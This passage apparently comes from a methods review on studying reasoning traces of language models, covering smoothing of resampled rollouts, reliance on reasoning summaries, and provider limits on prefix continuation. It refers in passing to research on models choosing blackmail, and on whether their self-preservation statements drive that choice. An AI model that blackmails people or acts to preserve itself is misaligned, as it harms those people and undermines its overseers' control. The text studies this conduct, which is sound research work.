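For the reasoning model, smoothing made 5 samples about as accurate as 25 unsmoothed ones, and 30 about as accurate as 93. At 100 samples, it added only about 10%. In the running example, 30 rollouts per sentence would take 7.5 million tokens instead of 25 million and, if this result carries over, give nearly the same accuracy. Bigelow and colleagues report that combining smoothing with wider spacing between positions can cut the budget to about an eighth while increasing error slightly.

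Wider spacing makes forks harder to locate. With 30 samples per position in the Llama traces, the average error near forks rose from 6.7 to 15.9 percentage points when the spacing increased from 4 to 16 tokens, and at 16 tokens the method effectively missed the fork. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and reference shares of each answer.

Smoothing is least useful at the largest forks, which matter most. It improved the estimates around forks where the distribution moved by at least 10 points, made no difference at a threshold of 15 points, and gave slightly worse estimates than the raw data at 20. Its 90% intervals were also much too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the two questions used to develop the method. The researchers therefore recommend using only the point estimates.

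Smoothing could also hide small effects. If one sentence changes the choice rate by two percentage points, the algorithm probably won't place a division there, and averaging will spread the change over neighbouring sentences. This makes smoothing unsuitable for testing whether a kind of sentence, such as the self-preservation statements in the blackmail traces, has any effect at all. It is better suited to finding promising sentences, which the researcher can then resample heavily and analyse without smoothing.

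The test covered only continuations of at most 1,536 tokens on questions with an answer key, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a decision like the twin prisoner's dilemma. An autonomous AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that future work choose where to sample next as results come in, which might save more compute.

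### Summaries instead of traces

Any interface that returns an answer is enough to measure choice rates. Measuring path shares also requires the text of the traces, which the three largest American providers withhold:

- OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from June 2026, states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason.
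- Google returns summaries of Gemini's thoughts, as of September 2026.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* states, as of November 2026, that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes the summaries, and recent Claude models return an empty field unless the user asks for one.

All three charge for the full reasoning, so a response that shows only a short summary can still be expensive. OpenAI and Google also report the number of reasoning tokens, so researchers can study whether longer reasoning correlates with a particular choice without seeing the reasoning text.

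A path share based on summaries depends on both the model that reasoned and the model that summarised. If symmetry reasoning appears in 30% of the summaries, it may appear in more of the traces, because the summariser can leave out an argument that the model raised and then dropped. Summaries are particularly weak evidence that a model never mentioned a hint. A researcher could estimate how much the summaries leave out by summarising traces from an open-weight model, coding both versions and comparing the labels. This estimate would be rough, because the commercial summariser may behave differently.

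Asking a model to reason in its visible answer doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Users can turn thinking off in Haiku 5.5, which could then write out an argument in its answer, but researchers would be studying the model in a different mode.

Commercial interfaces can also limit control over sampling. Recent Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, so a researcher can't test whether temperature affects the mix of paths.

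### Continuing from a supplied prefix

Resampling requires a model that will continue an unfinished trace supplied by the researcher. Claude 4.6 and later models reject requests that supply the beginning of the reply, and earlier Claude models reject them when thinking is on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide encrypted copies of the reasoning that users can send back to continue a conversation, but researchers can't read these copies or cut them at a chosen sentence.

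On its newest models, Anthropic also checks whether the text before the reasoning has changed. A transplant experiment would fail this check, because the researcher removes a hint from the question and then sends back the reasoning the model produced with the hint present.

DeepSeek lists a beta feature called Chat Prefix Completion for all its current models. Before paying for thousands of rollouts, a researcher should run a short test to check that the model continues an unfinished trace from the right sentence instead of starting a new one. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware control the whole text and don't need a provider's feature. The open-weight gpt-oss models also give access to their raw reasoning, although *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not.

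| Design | Access needed | Claude, GPT and Gemini through their providers | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring choice rates | Final choices | Yes | Yes |
| Coding or clustering traces | Full text of the traces | Summaries only | Yes |
| Resampling and transplanting | Full text and continuation from a prefix | No | Yes |
| Finding forks at single tokens | The same, plus token probabilities | No | Yes |
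| Clustering activations | Model weights | No | Yes |

These limits skew the evidence towards open-weight models. Macar and colleagues used only open-weight models, as did Bigelow and colleagues in *Forking Fast*. For the leading closed models, outside researchers can measure how often each choice occurs and which arguments appear in the summaries, but they can't test whether an argument in the trace changes the choice. The finding that self-preservation statements have little effect on blackmail therefore comes from four open-weight models, and applying it to Claude or GPT assumes that those models reason similarly. The companies that run the closed models could do the same experiments on the full traces.
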